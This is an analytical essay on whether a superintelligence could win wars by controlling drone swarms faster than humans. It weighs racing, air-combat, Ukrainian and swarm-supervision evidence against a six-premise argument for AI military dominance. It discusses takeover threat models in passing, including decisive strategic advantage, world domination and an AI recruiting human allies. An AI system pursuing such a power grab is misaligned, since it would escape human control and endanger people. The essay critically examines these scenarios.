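# Would a superintelligence win battles by controlling swarms and nanoscale machines faster than humans can?

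## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Some writers on artificial intelligence and war hold that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat human-controlled armed forces, because it could direct thousands or millions of machines at once and control each one faster and more precisely than a person can. The argument starts with steering a single aircraft and ends with the global military balance. A reader who accepts the first claim can easily go on to accept the last, even though the steps between them rest on different kinds of evidence.

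The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead describes "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. This system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world may slow it down. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, bases the scenario in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expects little practical difference between how an advanced AGI and a superintelligence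 would fight. The argument depends on a narrower set of abilities than these definitions describe. The machine has to steer and coordinate better than people and, in the stronger versions, also invent and build.

In a human-piloted force, people steer the vehicles, either from inside them or over a radio link, which is called remote piloting. With onboard autonomy, a computer in the vehicle senses and steers without a link to any controller. An AI could also run on a computer in a distant building and fly a drone by radio, but it would then depend on the radio link as much as a human remote pilot does.

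In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre uses the word "swarm" only for machines that manoeuvre independently and change their behaviour in response to one another, like players in a team sport. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that ten thousand drones working together are very different from ten thousand that each look for their own target. Swarms in this sense are still rare. He said that tens of thousands of drones were at the front in Ukraine, but that most were under remote control and hardly any were cooperating.

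The remaining terms concern scale and speed. An engagement is one bounded fight between forces in contact, as distinct from a campaign or a war. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is on a much larger scale. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which is a lead in technology and in other ways that is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months. Bostrom's own scheme, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, limits a fast takeoff to minutes to days and classes one that lasts months as moderate.

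### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei makes the boldest short statement of the claim. He writes that a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" could be "an unbeatable army" and defeat any military on earth, if powerful AI controlled the drones locally and a still stronger AI directed the whole force worldwide. He hedges the claim with "could" and makes it while warning that governments and other established actors might use AI to seize power.

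It also combines several advantages. One is control, and another is numbers in the millions or billions. He adds that AI research could make one country's drones far superior to everyone else's, quicker to manufacture and harder to disrupt electronically. Someone could therefore agree with all of it and still think that better control would change very little. If we separate its parts and add the other writers' contributions, the argument has six premises.

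1. *A machine controls each unit better than a person does.* Scharre calls superhuman reaction time AI's "gunslinger advantage" and expects militaries to automate wherever a split second helps a crew to survive.
2. *It coordinates many units better.* Scharre again: human cognition keeps closely cooperating teams to about a dozen members, and AI has no such limit.
3. *Better control produces lopsided losses.* Lacey predicts that a military which slows its tempo so that humans can intervene will see its forces shattered.
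4. *The advantage survives physical limits and countermeasures.* Amodei grants that a defender could send up drones of its own, but thinks such defences will work only for a side with comparably powerful AI. Lacey deals with broken radio links by letting some of the commanding software travel with the swarm.
5. *Smaller machines widen it.* Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping behind enemy lines, and later drones the size of mosquitoes.
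6. *Won engagements add up to strategic dominance.* For Aschenbrenner a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from history in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014): the Spanish twice conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men. Another commenter had objected that local rebels did much of the fighting. Kokotajlo's answer is that an AI would find human allies too.

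Some of these premises matter more than others. The first two compare one controller with another, and researchers can test each of them separately. The third links a difference in skill to the number of drones lost, and how strong that link is remains an open question: a controller that reacts twice as fast need not lose half as many drones. If the fifth were false, the argument would apply less widely but otherwise hold. If the fourth were false, the argument would be far weaker, because a machine that wins in simulation would lose where the enemy is jamming its signals with noise.

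The sixth premise concerns what happens beyond the battlefield, and Lacey is less sure of it, though he accepts nearly all of the argument up to this point. He says the loser of the opening battle may refuse to accept defeat, or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either can win decisively. In both cases, he expects that soldiers would have to take the ground in the traditional way. He adds that the AI systems may prove brittle in situations outside their training data.

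Scharre, the main source for the second premise, is even more cautious about timing. He considers small tactical swarms a near-term prospect but calls AI-driven swarming across the entire battlefield "likely decades away, if at all". In the Rodriguez interview he still spoke of several decades. He therefore supports the premise as a claim about what AI could do in principle, and does not predict that a particular army will soon do it.

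The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a more general doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the guide *Superintelligence 8*. Davis challenges the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to man with man's relation to a mouse. Davis suggests it may be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but have never ruled over them. Amodei makes a comparison similar to Bostrom's when he says that a country without equivalent AI would be in something like a war between humans and mice.

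Davis's objection has little force against the first two premises, because steering and coordinating are mental work, which a better or faster mind can be expected to do better. It is a serious objection to the third and sixth, where a mental advantage has to become a physical one through the available motors, batteries and factories.

### A hundred drones a side

Comparing fleets with the same hardware isolates the effect of control. Suppose two fleets of 100 identical drones fight over the same ground. People fly the first fleet by radio, one pilot to a drone, and a machine flies the second. If the fight is repeated often enough to even out luck, any remaining difference in losses comes from the controller.

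A superintelligence can react sooner than a human pilot and fly a tighter line through a turn. It can also keep two of its drones from chasing the same opponent while another slips past, or bring forty drones to the same place at the same instant, which pilots talking over headsets would struggle to do. It cannot fly a drone faster than the motors allow, keep it in the air on a flat battery, or see details the camera doesn't resolve.

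The gain from better steering is limited by how much performance human pilots leave unused. If a good pilot takes ten seconds to reach a target and the physical minimum is eight, a perfect controller saves two seconds, and further intelligence cannot save more. Any limit on the gain from better coordination is harder to calculate, which is one reason to treat the first two premises separately.

The usual measure of a lopsided fight is the exchange ratio, enemy losses divided by own losses, but it doesn't separate the effect of control from the effect of hardware. If the machine's 100 drones destroy 100 opponents of the same design and 20 of its own are lost, the ratio is 5, and the advantage comes entirely from the controller. If the machine instead brings 1,000 drones of a newer design and again loses 20 while destroying 100, the ratio is still 5, but numbers or design may explain most of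 the advantage, so the result is nearly worthless as evidence about control.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example, the Gulf War of 1991, is of this second kind. *Situational Awareness* puts the American-led coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. He credits guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights, better fighter jets and an edge in reconnaissance. Most of that is equipment, and people commanded both armies. The war is therefore good evidence that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can produce a rout, but hardly any evidence of what a superior controller would achieve with the same tanks.

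He describes a similar future, in which superintelligence compresses a century of military invention into less than a decade and robot factories turn out drones by the billion. He may be right, but the advantage would then come from laboratories and factories, and would arrive only as fast as they could develop and build the weapons. A better controller could in principle take over machines that already exist, so the difference matters for any claim about what an AI could do in its first weeks.

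The comparison is harder to keep fair in practice. A machine that steers the drones from outside needs the radio link. One that steers from inside needs an onboard computer, which adds weight and uses power, so the two fleets are no longer identical. The fair solution is to fit the same computer to both fleets and leave it idle in the one flown by humans. The first fleet also needs 100 trained pilots and the second needs none, so a real army that switched could spend the savings on more drones. That would be a real gain made possible by better control, but it should count as an advantage in numbers.

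### Dominate whom?

Strategic superiority is relative. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Superiority in a single battle also depends on the opponent, and writers who say that AI would dominate "humans" could mean any of three quite different enemies.

The easiest enemy is people flying by hand with no automatic help. Dominating them means beating human reflexes and teamwork, which may not take a superintelligence; fast, specialised software might be enough. But almost nobody fights like this any more. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, for threats that arrive too quickly for people to respond. The crew of an American warship can set its defences to detect and shoot down incoming missiles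 automatically.

A realistic enemy today is therefore people with ordinary automation. They can already react at machine speed in at least some tasks, so speed gives the AI less of an advantage and it has to win through judgement and coordination. Chess offers a small test of such a team. A commenter under Katja Grace's post cites a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with an older program rated about 3050, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer program rated 3290. Both sides in chess have the same pieces, which makes it a very pure same-hardware comparison, and the grandmaster's help did not make up for the weaker engine. The match was only four games, though, and both sides could see the whole board, while commanders can rarely see the whole battlefield.

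The claim changes when the enemy is people who also have advanced AI. Human slowness is then no longer the deciding factor, unless one side insists on waiting for its humans. Lacey writes that victory in a war between two such forces may depend on the enemy's AI failing to keep pace. Amodei says much the same of countermeasures in general, which he thinks reduce to a question of the balance of power in AI. He worries that the balance may not last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a small lead could grow. Dominating this enemy requires a large enough lead over its AI, and the limits of human pilots don't affect how large that lead must be.

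It would also be hard to know who was ahead. In the Rodriguez interview, Scharre worries that governments cannot measure the quality of a swarming algorithm the way they can count tanks and aircraft, and that two countries might learn whose was better only by fighting.

Bostrom sets a higher standard than any of these. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he says an AI has a "superpower" only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, including everyone else's automation and AI. A drone race in which software beats a human champion is evidence about competing with unaided people. It is weaker evidence about fighting a navy with automatic defences, and no evidence about fighting a rival with its own AI.

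## How much better does a machine fly one vehicle?

Human and machine pilots repeat the same four steps to fly a drone: sense the surroundings, estimate the drone's position and motion, choose a command, and carry it out by changing the speed of the motors. Each step takes time, and the drone keeps moving during it.

### Where the time goes

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest comparison. The researchers built Swift, an autonomous racing drone, and reported a delay of 40 milliseconds from sensing to command, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots.

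A machine's delay comes partly from its camera and partly from the software that interprets the pictures. Swift's camera takes 30 pictures a second, so up to 33 milliseconds can pass before an event appears in one. In *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), software then needed 24 to 30 milliseconds per picture to locate the gates of a race track. Between pictures, a drone estimates its position using an inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation. The chip in the racing drone described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) provides readings at least 1,000 times a second. Remote pilots have no equivalent, because they sit on the ground and cannot feel the drone move.

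The neural network that flies this last drone, built at Delft University of Technology, sends new motor commands 500 times a second. Reacting to a new obstacle takes longer than the 2 milliseconds between commands, because the obstacle cannot affect them until the camera has recorded it and the software has found it. The propellers then need time to change speed, and better software cannot shorten that delay. A command can jump from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds, but in the team's model of the drone the propellers take about 25 milliseconds to complete 63 percent of a change in speed.

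A remote link adds its own delay. Over a few kilometres, the radio signal takes only microseconds, and nearly all of the delay comes from the camera, video encoder and screen, typically some tens of milliseconds. A geostationary satellite link adds much more. The satellite orbits at about 35,800 kilometres, so sending a picture to the pilot and a command back through it takes about 480 milliseconds at the speed of light, whether the pilot is a human or an AI.

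| Delay | Distance covered at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| 480 ms: signal to and from a pilot by geostationary satellite | 12 m |
| 250 ms: round figure for human reaction | 6.25 m |
| 220 ms: expert drone pilots | 5.5 m |
| 40 ms: Swift | 1 m |
| 10 ms: hypothetical faster onboard controller | 0.25 m |

Whether those metres matter depends on how much warning the controller gets. Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, and an obstacle comes into view 20 metres ahead, 0.8 seconds before impact. A pilot who responds after 220 milliseconds has 0.58 seconds left and moves the drone 3.4 metres aside. A machine that responds after 40 milliseconds has 0.76 seconds left and moves it 5.8 metres. If the drone needs five metres to clear the obstacle, only the machine avoids the crash. Cutting the machine's delay to 10 milliseconds adds less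 than half a metre.

Now suppose the drone's controller sees a target 5 kilometres away, closing at 50 m/s. They meet in 100 seconds, and a human pilot's slower reaction uses up about 0.2 of those seconds. Other factors matter more, such as whether the sensor really detected the target at that distance and whether the drone has enough battery to reach it.

### Races against human champions

Drone racing comes close to comparing machine and human pilots on the same hardware. Swift, an autonomous system, and three human champions flew drones of equal weight, shape and propulsion in three-lap races on a 75-metre course with seven gates. The human pilots had a week to practise. Swift raced using its onboard camera, inertial unit and computer, although its builders had earlier used an external tracking system on the same course to improve its training. It won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest race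 was half a second quicker than the best human one.

Reaction speed explains only part of this. Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the humans on average, about a quarter of that half-second. It gained most of the rest in tight turns, where it flew a shorter line. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesize that it plans over a longer stretch of track than human pilots, who look about one gate ahead. A short reaction delay may also make tight turns safer to attempt. Swift lost ten races, four by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent, and two by being slower.

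Bosello and colleagues, at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, matched the hardware even more closely. They gave human pilots copies of their autonomous drone, with lead-filled dummies in place of its computer and special camera. On an indoor track where external cameras recorded every movement, the machine averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using only its own sensors, and the South Korean world champion Minchan Kim averaged 4.71. In a hangar without those cameras, Kim averaged 5.80 seconds and the machine 6.02. Two other professionals, both ranked in the top ten of their league, averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds on the first track, so the gaps between Kim and the other pilots there were far larger than the gap between Kim and the machine.

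The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much faster a machine could fly. When external cameras supplied the drone's near-exact position, the machine's average lap time fell about 5 percent, from 4.65 to 4.44 seconds. Kim's best lap took 3.84 seconds, which shows that the drone could go much faster than the machine usually flew it. The team had planned the machine's route cautiously, for a thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, when a fully charged drone could produce about 7 times its weight. On a fixed path, lap time is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the available acceleration. Ignoring air resistance, using all the thrust would therefore cut the 4.44 seconds to about 3.3, some 15 percent below Kim's best lap. This estimate is crude, since a better controller might also find a shorter path, but it suggests that even a perfect pilot could not fly this drone several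 times as fast as a champion, because the motors are too weak.

An AI first beat human drone-racing champions in an independently organised tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the AI teams' drones and set up eleven gates in a 100-by-30-metre hall. Each AI drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial unit, and had no outside help in finding its position. The Delft team's drone flew two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while its human opponents recorded no time in either heat. The fastest human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds.

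The final is less well documented, because the results list no time for either side. A member of the Delft team told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where researchers first developed the control method, that the team's drone had crossed the line first. He also said that the team had adjusted the network between runs, so the machine still had human help. The rules required only that the AI teams' drones match one another, whereas Swift's drone matched those of the human pilots.

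Other AI entries did much worse. Two recorded no time in heats they lost to humans. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that finished on the podium in several categories but reached only 43.2 km/h in the solo time trial. Delft's peaked at about 102 km/h (28.23 m/s). Faster flight was also less reliable. The network that won Delft the time trial completed five of its seven flights, while a slower, more cautious one completed 88 percent of 43. The faster network crashed twice, both times when the drone's accelerations exceeded what its inertial chip could measure.

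*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, February 2026) compares the Delft win with the program AlphaGo's defeat of human Go champions and calls it a similar but overlooked moment for war. A month before the note appeared, Kim had beaten TII's racing drone in a best-of-nine final at the same championship.

*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), which TII itself published, reports that Kim often let the AI drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. With the score at four wins each, the AI drone clipped a gate in the ninth heat and could not recover. A TII researcher said recovery was the difference, because Kim had also fallen but had been able to fly on. The AI drones again had a single camera and an inertial unit. DRONELIFE's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing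 Performance* (2026) gives TII's fastest lap on a clear track as 12.032 seconds, the best of any AI team. Kim's five-to-four win is too close to establish which side was better, but it shows that the best pilots could still compete with machines after the 2025 result.

The AI Grand Prix, a larger contest run in 2026 by the defence company Anduril, cannot show how well machines fly compared with humans, because no human pilots take part. All teams fly identical drones, so the race compares the teams' software. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reported before the final that a Czech team had reached the last ten out of thousands. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that the final would be held in Columbus, Ohio, in November 2026.

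Even the best racing results depend on unusually helpful surroundings. The Delft software has a map of the track and looks for rectangular gates of known size, but a drone in battle would have no map of where the enemy will be. Bahnam and colleagues note that people can adapt to differently shaped gates without training, while their system cannot. Their drone also had no way to avoid other aircraft, and it hit one in a race between four AI drones.

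### Air combat

Tests with fighter aircraft are closer to war, but they make it harder to isolate the controller's skill. In the best known, the AlphaDogfight trials held in August 2020 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights with guns. The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position and motion, so it could skip most of the first two steps of the control loop, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The AI also made frequent head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to practise because of the risk of collision. There were no missiles and no second enemy. The score is good evidence that software can choose manoeuvres and aim well at close range when it has perfect information, but it doesn't show how well the same software would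 do if it first had to find its opponent.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, AI software flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The flights showed that such software could handle a real jet at close quarters. But DARPA and the Air Force did not publish who won, and mock fights without live weapons don't test what happens after a missile launch.

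The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested combat at longer range in May and June 2025. Helsing's AI, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles, and told the pilot on board when to fire. In the last of three flights, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies reported that the AI could do the job, but gave no score comparing it with human pilots in the same exercises. Quick reactions matter less at these distances. Two aircraft 60 kilometres apart, closing at 600 m/s, have 100 seconds before they meet. The fight depends on which radar detects the other aircraft first, how far each missile can fly, and when each side decides to fire and turn away. An AI could be better at those decisions, but reacting 200 milliseconds sooner would help very little.

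Taking the pilot out of a fighter also removes the limit set by how much acceleration a person can stand. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can stand about 9 g, nine times the acceleration of gravity, for a short time. At 250 m/s, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 700 metres, and an 18 g turn about half that. But the F-16 is built for only about 9 g, so an AI flying an existing F-16 could not safely make the tighter turn. That would require a new, stronger aircraft, so the advantage would come from hardware. The difference disappears for small drones because their human pilots are on the ground. A person flying Delft's racing drone by radio would not feel the 7 g of thrust it could produce.

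### Hit rates in Ukraine

The closest thing to a wartime comparison of human and machine control on the same hardware comes from small attack drones. A pilot normally steers one by video until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, but onboard software steers the last stretch. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that the Archer AI drone has this function. Its maker, Neros Technologies, also builds the drones for the AI Grand Prix. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros because of its competition results, but the competition ranks complete drones, so those results don't show how much the guidance contributed.

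The most useful public figures for Ukraine come from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She estimated that drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous guidance. At the middle of each range, a force would need nearly seven drones per hit under manual control and about 1.3 with autonomous guidance. If these figures are right, the gain is far larger than in any drone race.

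These figures are estimates, though, and no one has published a controlled trial to support them. A fair test would send the same drones with equally good pilots against similar targets, and switch the guidance on for a random half of the attacks. In practice, units may have saved the newer drones for easier targets or given them to their best crews, which would inflate the figures. Manufacturers also benefit from high numbers.

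A second problem, which better record-keeping would not solve, is that part of the gain comes from not needing a radio link. Pilots often lose their video just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped too low for the radio signal, but the software keeps steering. It would therefore have an advantage even if it steered no better than a person.

Invented numbers illustrate how much of the gain could come from not needing a radio link. Suppose pilots hit with 15 of 100 drones but lose the video on 70. That means they hit with 15 of the 30 drones that still had video, or 50 percent. If self-guided drones hit 75 percent of the time, not needing the link multiplies the hit rate by about 3.3, and better steering multiplies it by only 1.5. If pilots lost the video less often, better steering would account for more of the gain. The link plausibly matters more, because a drone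 at 25 m/s takes eight seconds to cover its last 200 metres. A pilot with a clear view can correct the aim several times in those eight seconds, at least against a slow target.

### Which tasks reward speed?

Most of these cases can be sorted by how much of the time between detection and contact the controller's delay takes up. A human pilot's delay takes up more than a quarter of that time for the obstacle at 20 metres and about 0.2 percent for the target at 5 kilometres. The share is also large for flying fast through a building or a wood, dodging at close range, fighting with guns and striking a small drone that swerves at the last moment. It is small for searching for a hidden vehicle, flying a long way to a known target and fighting with long-range missiles.

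Many real tasks contain both kinds of problem. An interceptor drone may fly towards an attacking drone for a minute, then have one second to hit a small, agile target. At 50 m/s, ten seconds' earlier warning lets it fly 500 metres further. Saving 180 milliseconds at launch, the gap between Swift and an expert pilot, gains 9 metres. The same 180 milliseconds may decide whether it hits the target in the final second, but only if the radar detected the attacker early enough for the interceptor to reach it.

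The first premise of the argument for AI dominance is therefore true for tasks that allow very little time. For other tasks, whether it holds depends more on judgement than on reflexes. Fast control also doesn't require a superintelligence. Delft's control network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs on a small processor inside the flight controller, although finding the gates takes a larger onboard computer. An army that can afford such components can give its human operators much of the same speed by letting software steer the last stretch, as some Ukrainian units already do.

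## How many units can one controller direct?

Scharre bases his limit of about a dozen people in a closely cooperating team on sport and the army. Few team sports field more players than that per side, and infantry squads usually have seven to fourteen soldiers. He asked Rodriguez to imagine a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Armies coordinate larger groups through hierarchy. A commander directs three to five units, and the leader of each directs three to five smaller ones. The number of units that one commander can direct effectively is called the span of control. Scharre argues that an AI would not need these layers and could coordinate hundreds or thousands of independently moving machines.

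This argument covers two different human limits. Soldiers in a squad have to keep adjusting to one another, while a general gives orders to a few subordinates, who pass them down. If each commander directs five subordinates, six levels of command reach 15,625 soldiers, so hierarchy already lets people direct large forces. But orders take time to travel down, reports lose detail on the way up, and soldiers move in formation partly because many small units manoeuvring separately at close quarters might shoot each other. An AI could largely avoid these problems, but so could a person who gives one order to ordinary software and lets it do the coordinating, because the human limit then applies only to the work the person still does.

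### How much attention does each machine need?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to calculate the limit in 2003. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain their measure, called fan-out, which estimates how many identical robots one operator can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to the robot. If each robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 5 seconds, the operator can serve 12 others before returning to the first, for a total of 13. The numbers in this example and in the other rows below are invented.

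| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 s | 5 s | 13 |
| Better display and controls | 60 s | 2.5 s | 25 |
| More onboard autonomy | 600 s | 5 s | 121 |
| The same robots under attack | 20 s | 5 s | 5 |
| AI controller, original robots | 60 s | 0.005 s | 12,001 |

The last row puts numbers on Scharre's argument. A controller that thinks a thousand times faster can run nearly a thousand times as many machines. But in the third row, a human with the same abilities can run nine times as many machines as before. If an army has 100 machines of that kind, one person can already run them all, and an AI's ability to run thousands more is of no use until someone builds them.

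The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time. In the starting case, an operator with 13 robots has no spare time, and if three of them need help at once, two must wait. In a fight, the enemy may cause trouble for many robots in the same second.

Operators can also give one order to a whole group, which takes roughly the same effort whether the group has ten members or a hundred. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) likewise found that workload could stay constant as swarms grew, provided that operators did not control the members one by one. When every robot needs its own orders, the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. It can grow faster if the operator must also coordinate them, for example by switching between two robots to keep the box they are pushing straight. Taranta and colleagues cite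 research in which people managed eight to twelve robots individually, but only a few drones if the drones could not plan routes and avoid obstacles themselves.

People lose track when they have to watch individual machines. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next. After a small reduction, people often felt as burdened as before, so an operator who loses two drones may get no immediate relief. The task was deliberately artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues stress that the number of units one operator can control has no fixed limit, because it depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

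### One operator and 174 machines

The best-documented field tests come from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which ran exercises at American training sites from 2018 to 2021. Two teams, led by the defence companies Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built swarms from cheap commercial drones and small ground robots. The final exercise, in November 2021, took place at Fort Campbell in a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. The organisers put up 1,901 printed markers to represent fighters, bombs, medics and pieces of intelligence, and Bluetooth signals simulated weapons.

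Northrop Grumman's operator drew areas and routes on a digital map and chose a tactic for each, such as scanning an area from above. Software then picked the machines and divided up the work. In one mission, nine tactics were enough to send out every available machine. By the end of the exercise, one operator was controlling 174 machines at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. In a run with 100 machines, the swarm found about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes.

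But the operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the machines, a field officer, eight or nine support staff and a visiting network engineer. That makes 13 or 14 people in all, or roughly 13 machines per person. Much of the extra work was maintenance, transport and safety, so 174 is still a fair figure for how many machines one person could direct, but a force that size needs many more people to run it.

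Technical problems with the machines limited the swarm more than the operator's attention did. The ground robots could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, a problem that a faster operator would not have fixed. As a result, the team mostly took part in the reconnaissance phase of a mission that was supposed to end with a raid and the capture of key ground. Taranta and colleagues report that hardware errors and missing automation sometimes left the operator with no useful order to give, so machines stood idle.

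A widely repeated claim that one person handled 110 drones 97 percent of the time comes from the Raytheon team at the same exercise. The team's operator, or swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model, and had no direct view of the machines. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the team's two trained commanders. It estimated their overall workload by combining sensor measurements of mental, spoken, auditory and physical effort with a model of visual effort. An algorithm classed 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates as overload, and the claim's 97 percent refers to the other 96.8 percent.

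The largest mission involved 110 drones and, according to ZME Science, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 additional vehicles. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* gives 130 physical machines and 30 simulated ones for a run at the same exercise. The 3.2 percent figure covers the commanders' shifts as a whole, during which the size of the swarm varied, so it doesn't show how they coped with 110 drones in particular. It also measures strain rather than performance, although Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions.

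The reported size of the swarm grew as the story was retold. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* puts the largest deployment at up to 250 vehicles at once. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said the project aimed for 250 vehicles and used "over a hundred" in the final exercise.

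The timing of the overload may matter more than its average. Adams said in the interview that it came in spells of three to five minutes, typically in very stressful situations, such as a day with winds of 29 miles an hour. Workload also rose while a commander prepared a new "play", a ready-made group manoeuvre, and dropped once the machines had their orders. Overload for 3.2 percent of a three-hour shift amounts to just under six minutes. Those minutes would matter more in a battle than in a reconnaissance exercise, because they could coincide with an enemy attack.

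OFFSET hardly tested this, because its enemy was mostly markers on walls and boxes. Some could disable a robot that came close, but they couldn't plan. A later American army study used human opponents. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulator running a mixed force that included two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and smaller drones launched from other vehicles. Their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. This is encouraging for human control, but the force had far more people per machine than an OFFSET swarm.

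The claim that one Chinese soldier can direct 200 drones has weaker support. It comes from a January 2026 programme on the state broadcaster CCTV about work at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Outsiders cannot check a television report as they can the OFFSET papers. The number is plausible, since an American operator had directed 174 machines more than four years earlier. But it means little without knowing what the drones decided for themselves, because telling 200 drones to search a valley is much easier than choosing a route for each.

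### What did the machines decide in 2026?

More recent tests have used far fewer machines but given each one more to do. On 15 October 2026, DARPA sent four driverless ground vehicles to look for targets as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, drawing on the US Army's account, reports that a simulated warning from satellite imagery started the mission and an operator assigned it to the team. The lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill, then stopped to wait for instructions while two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away.

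The vehicles drove, searched, detected and tracked by themselves. People set the mission and the general route and looked at a cropped picture of each detection. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* stresses that a human had to approve any engagement. The vehicles came from DARPA's RACER programme, which focused mainly on fast off-road driving. DARPA says its software anticipates what is likely to happen next from incomplete information. Driving off-road without help greatly lengthens a vehicle's neglect time, but a test of four vehicles doesn't show whether the method would work with hundreds.

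Will Knight's *This Defense Company Made AI Agents That Blow Things Up* (Wired, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the American start-up Scout AI left more to the software. A person ordered the destruction of a truck, and a large AI model turned the order into instructions for smaller models that controlled one ground vehicle and two drones. The machines found and destroyed the truck. The company was showing its own product against a target that could not fight back, so the demonstration is evidence that such a system can work once, but not of how often it would fail.

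When a person must approve each strike, an arrangement known as human in the loop, the time that person needs limits how fast a swarm can attack, however autonomous the drones are. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a target within the same minute, and a person needs ten seconds to judge each picture. One person would need almost three hours, and finishing within a minute would take 167 people. With a human on the loop, who watches and can stop strikes, the drones don't have to wait. An AI commander would have a large advantage over an army that requires approval, but so would ordinary software with permission to shoot, because the advantage comes from the rules each side has chosen.

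The largest displays of drones involve much less decision-making than any of these tests. Light shows have put more than ten thousand drones in the air at once, but the software gives each drone its mission in advance, derived from a simulation, according to a paper on air traffic control by the company Tempest Droneworx. If one drone drops out, the others normally carry on and leave a gap, whereas in a swarm another drone would detect the loss and take its place. Raytheon's drones did something like this in OFFSET when one with a low battery signaled for a replacement, which flew out to take over its task. Scharre's example from real combat is an attack in Gaza in June 2021, in which Israel allegedly used the first true drone swarm.

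### The best plan and a good plan

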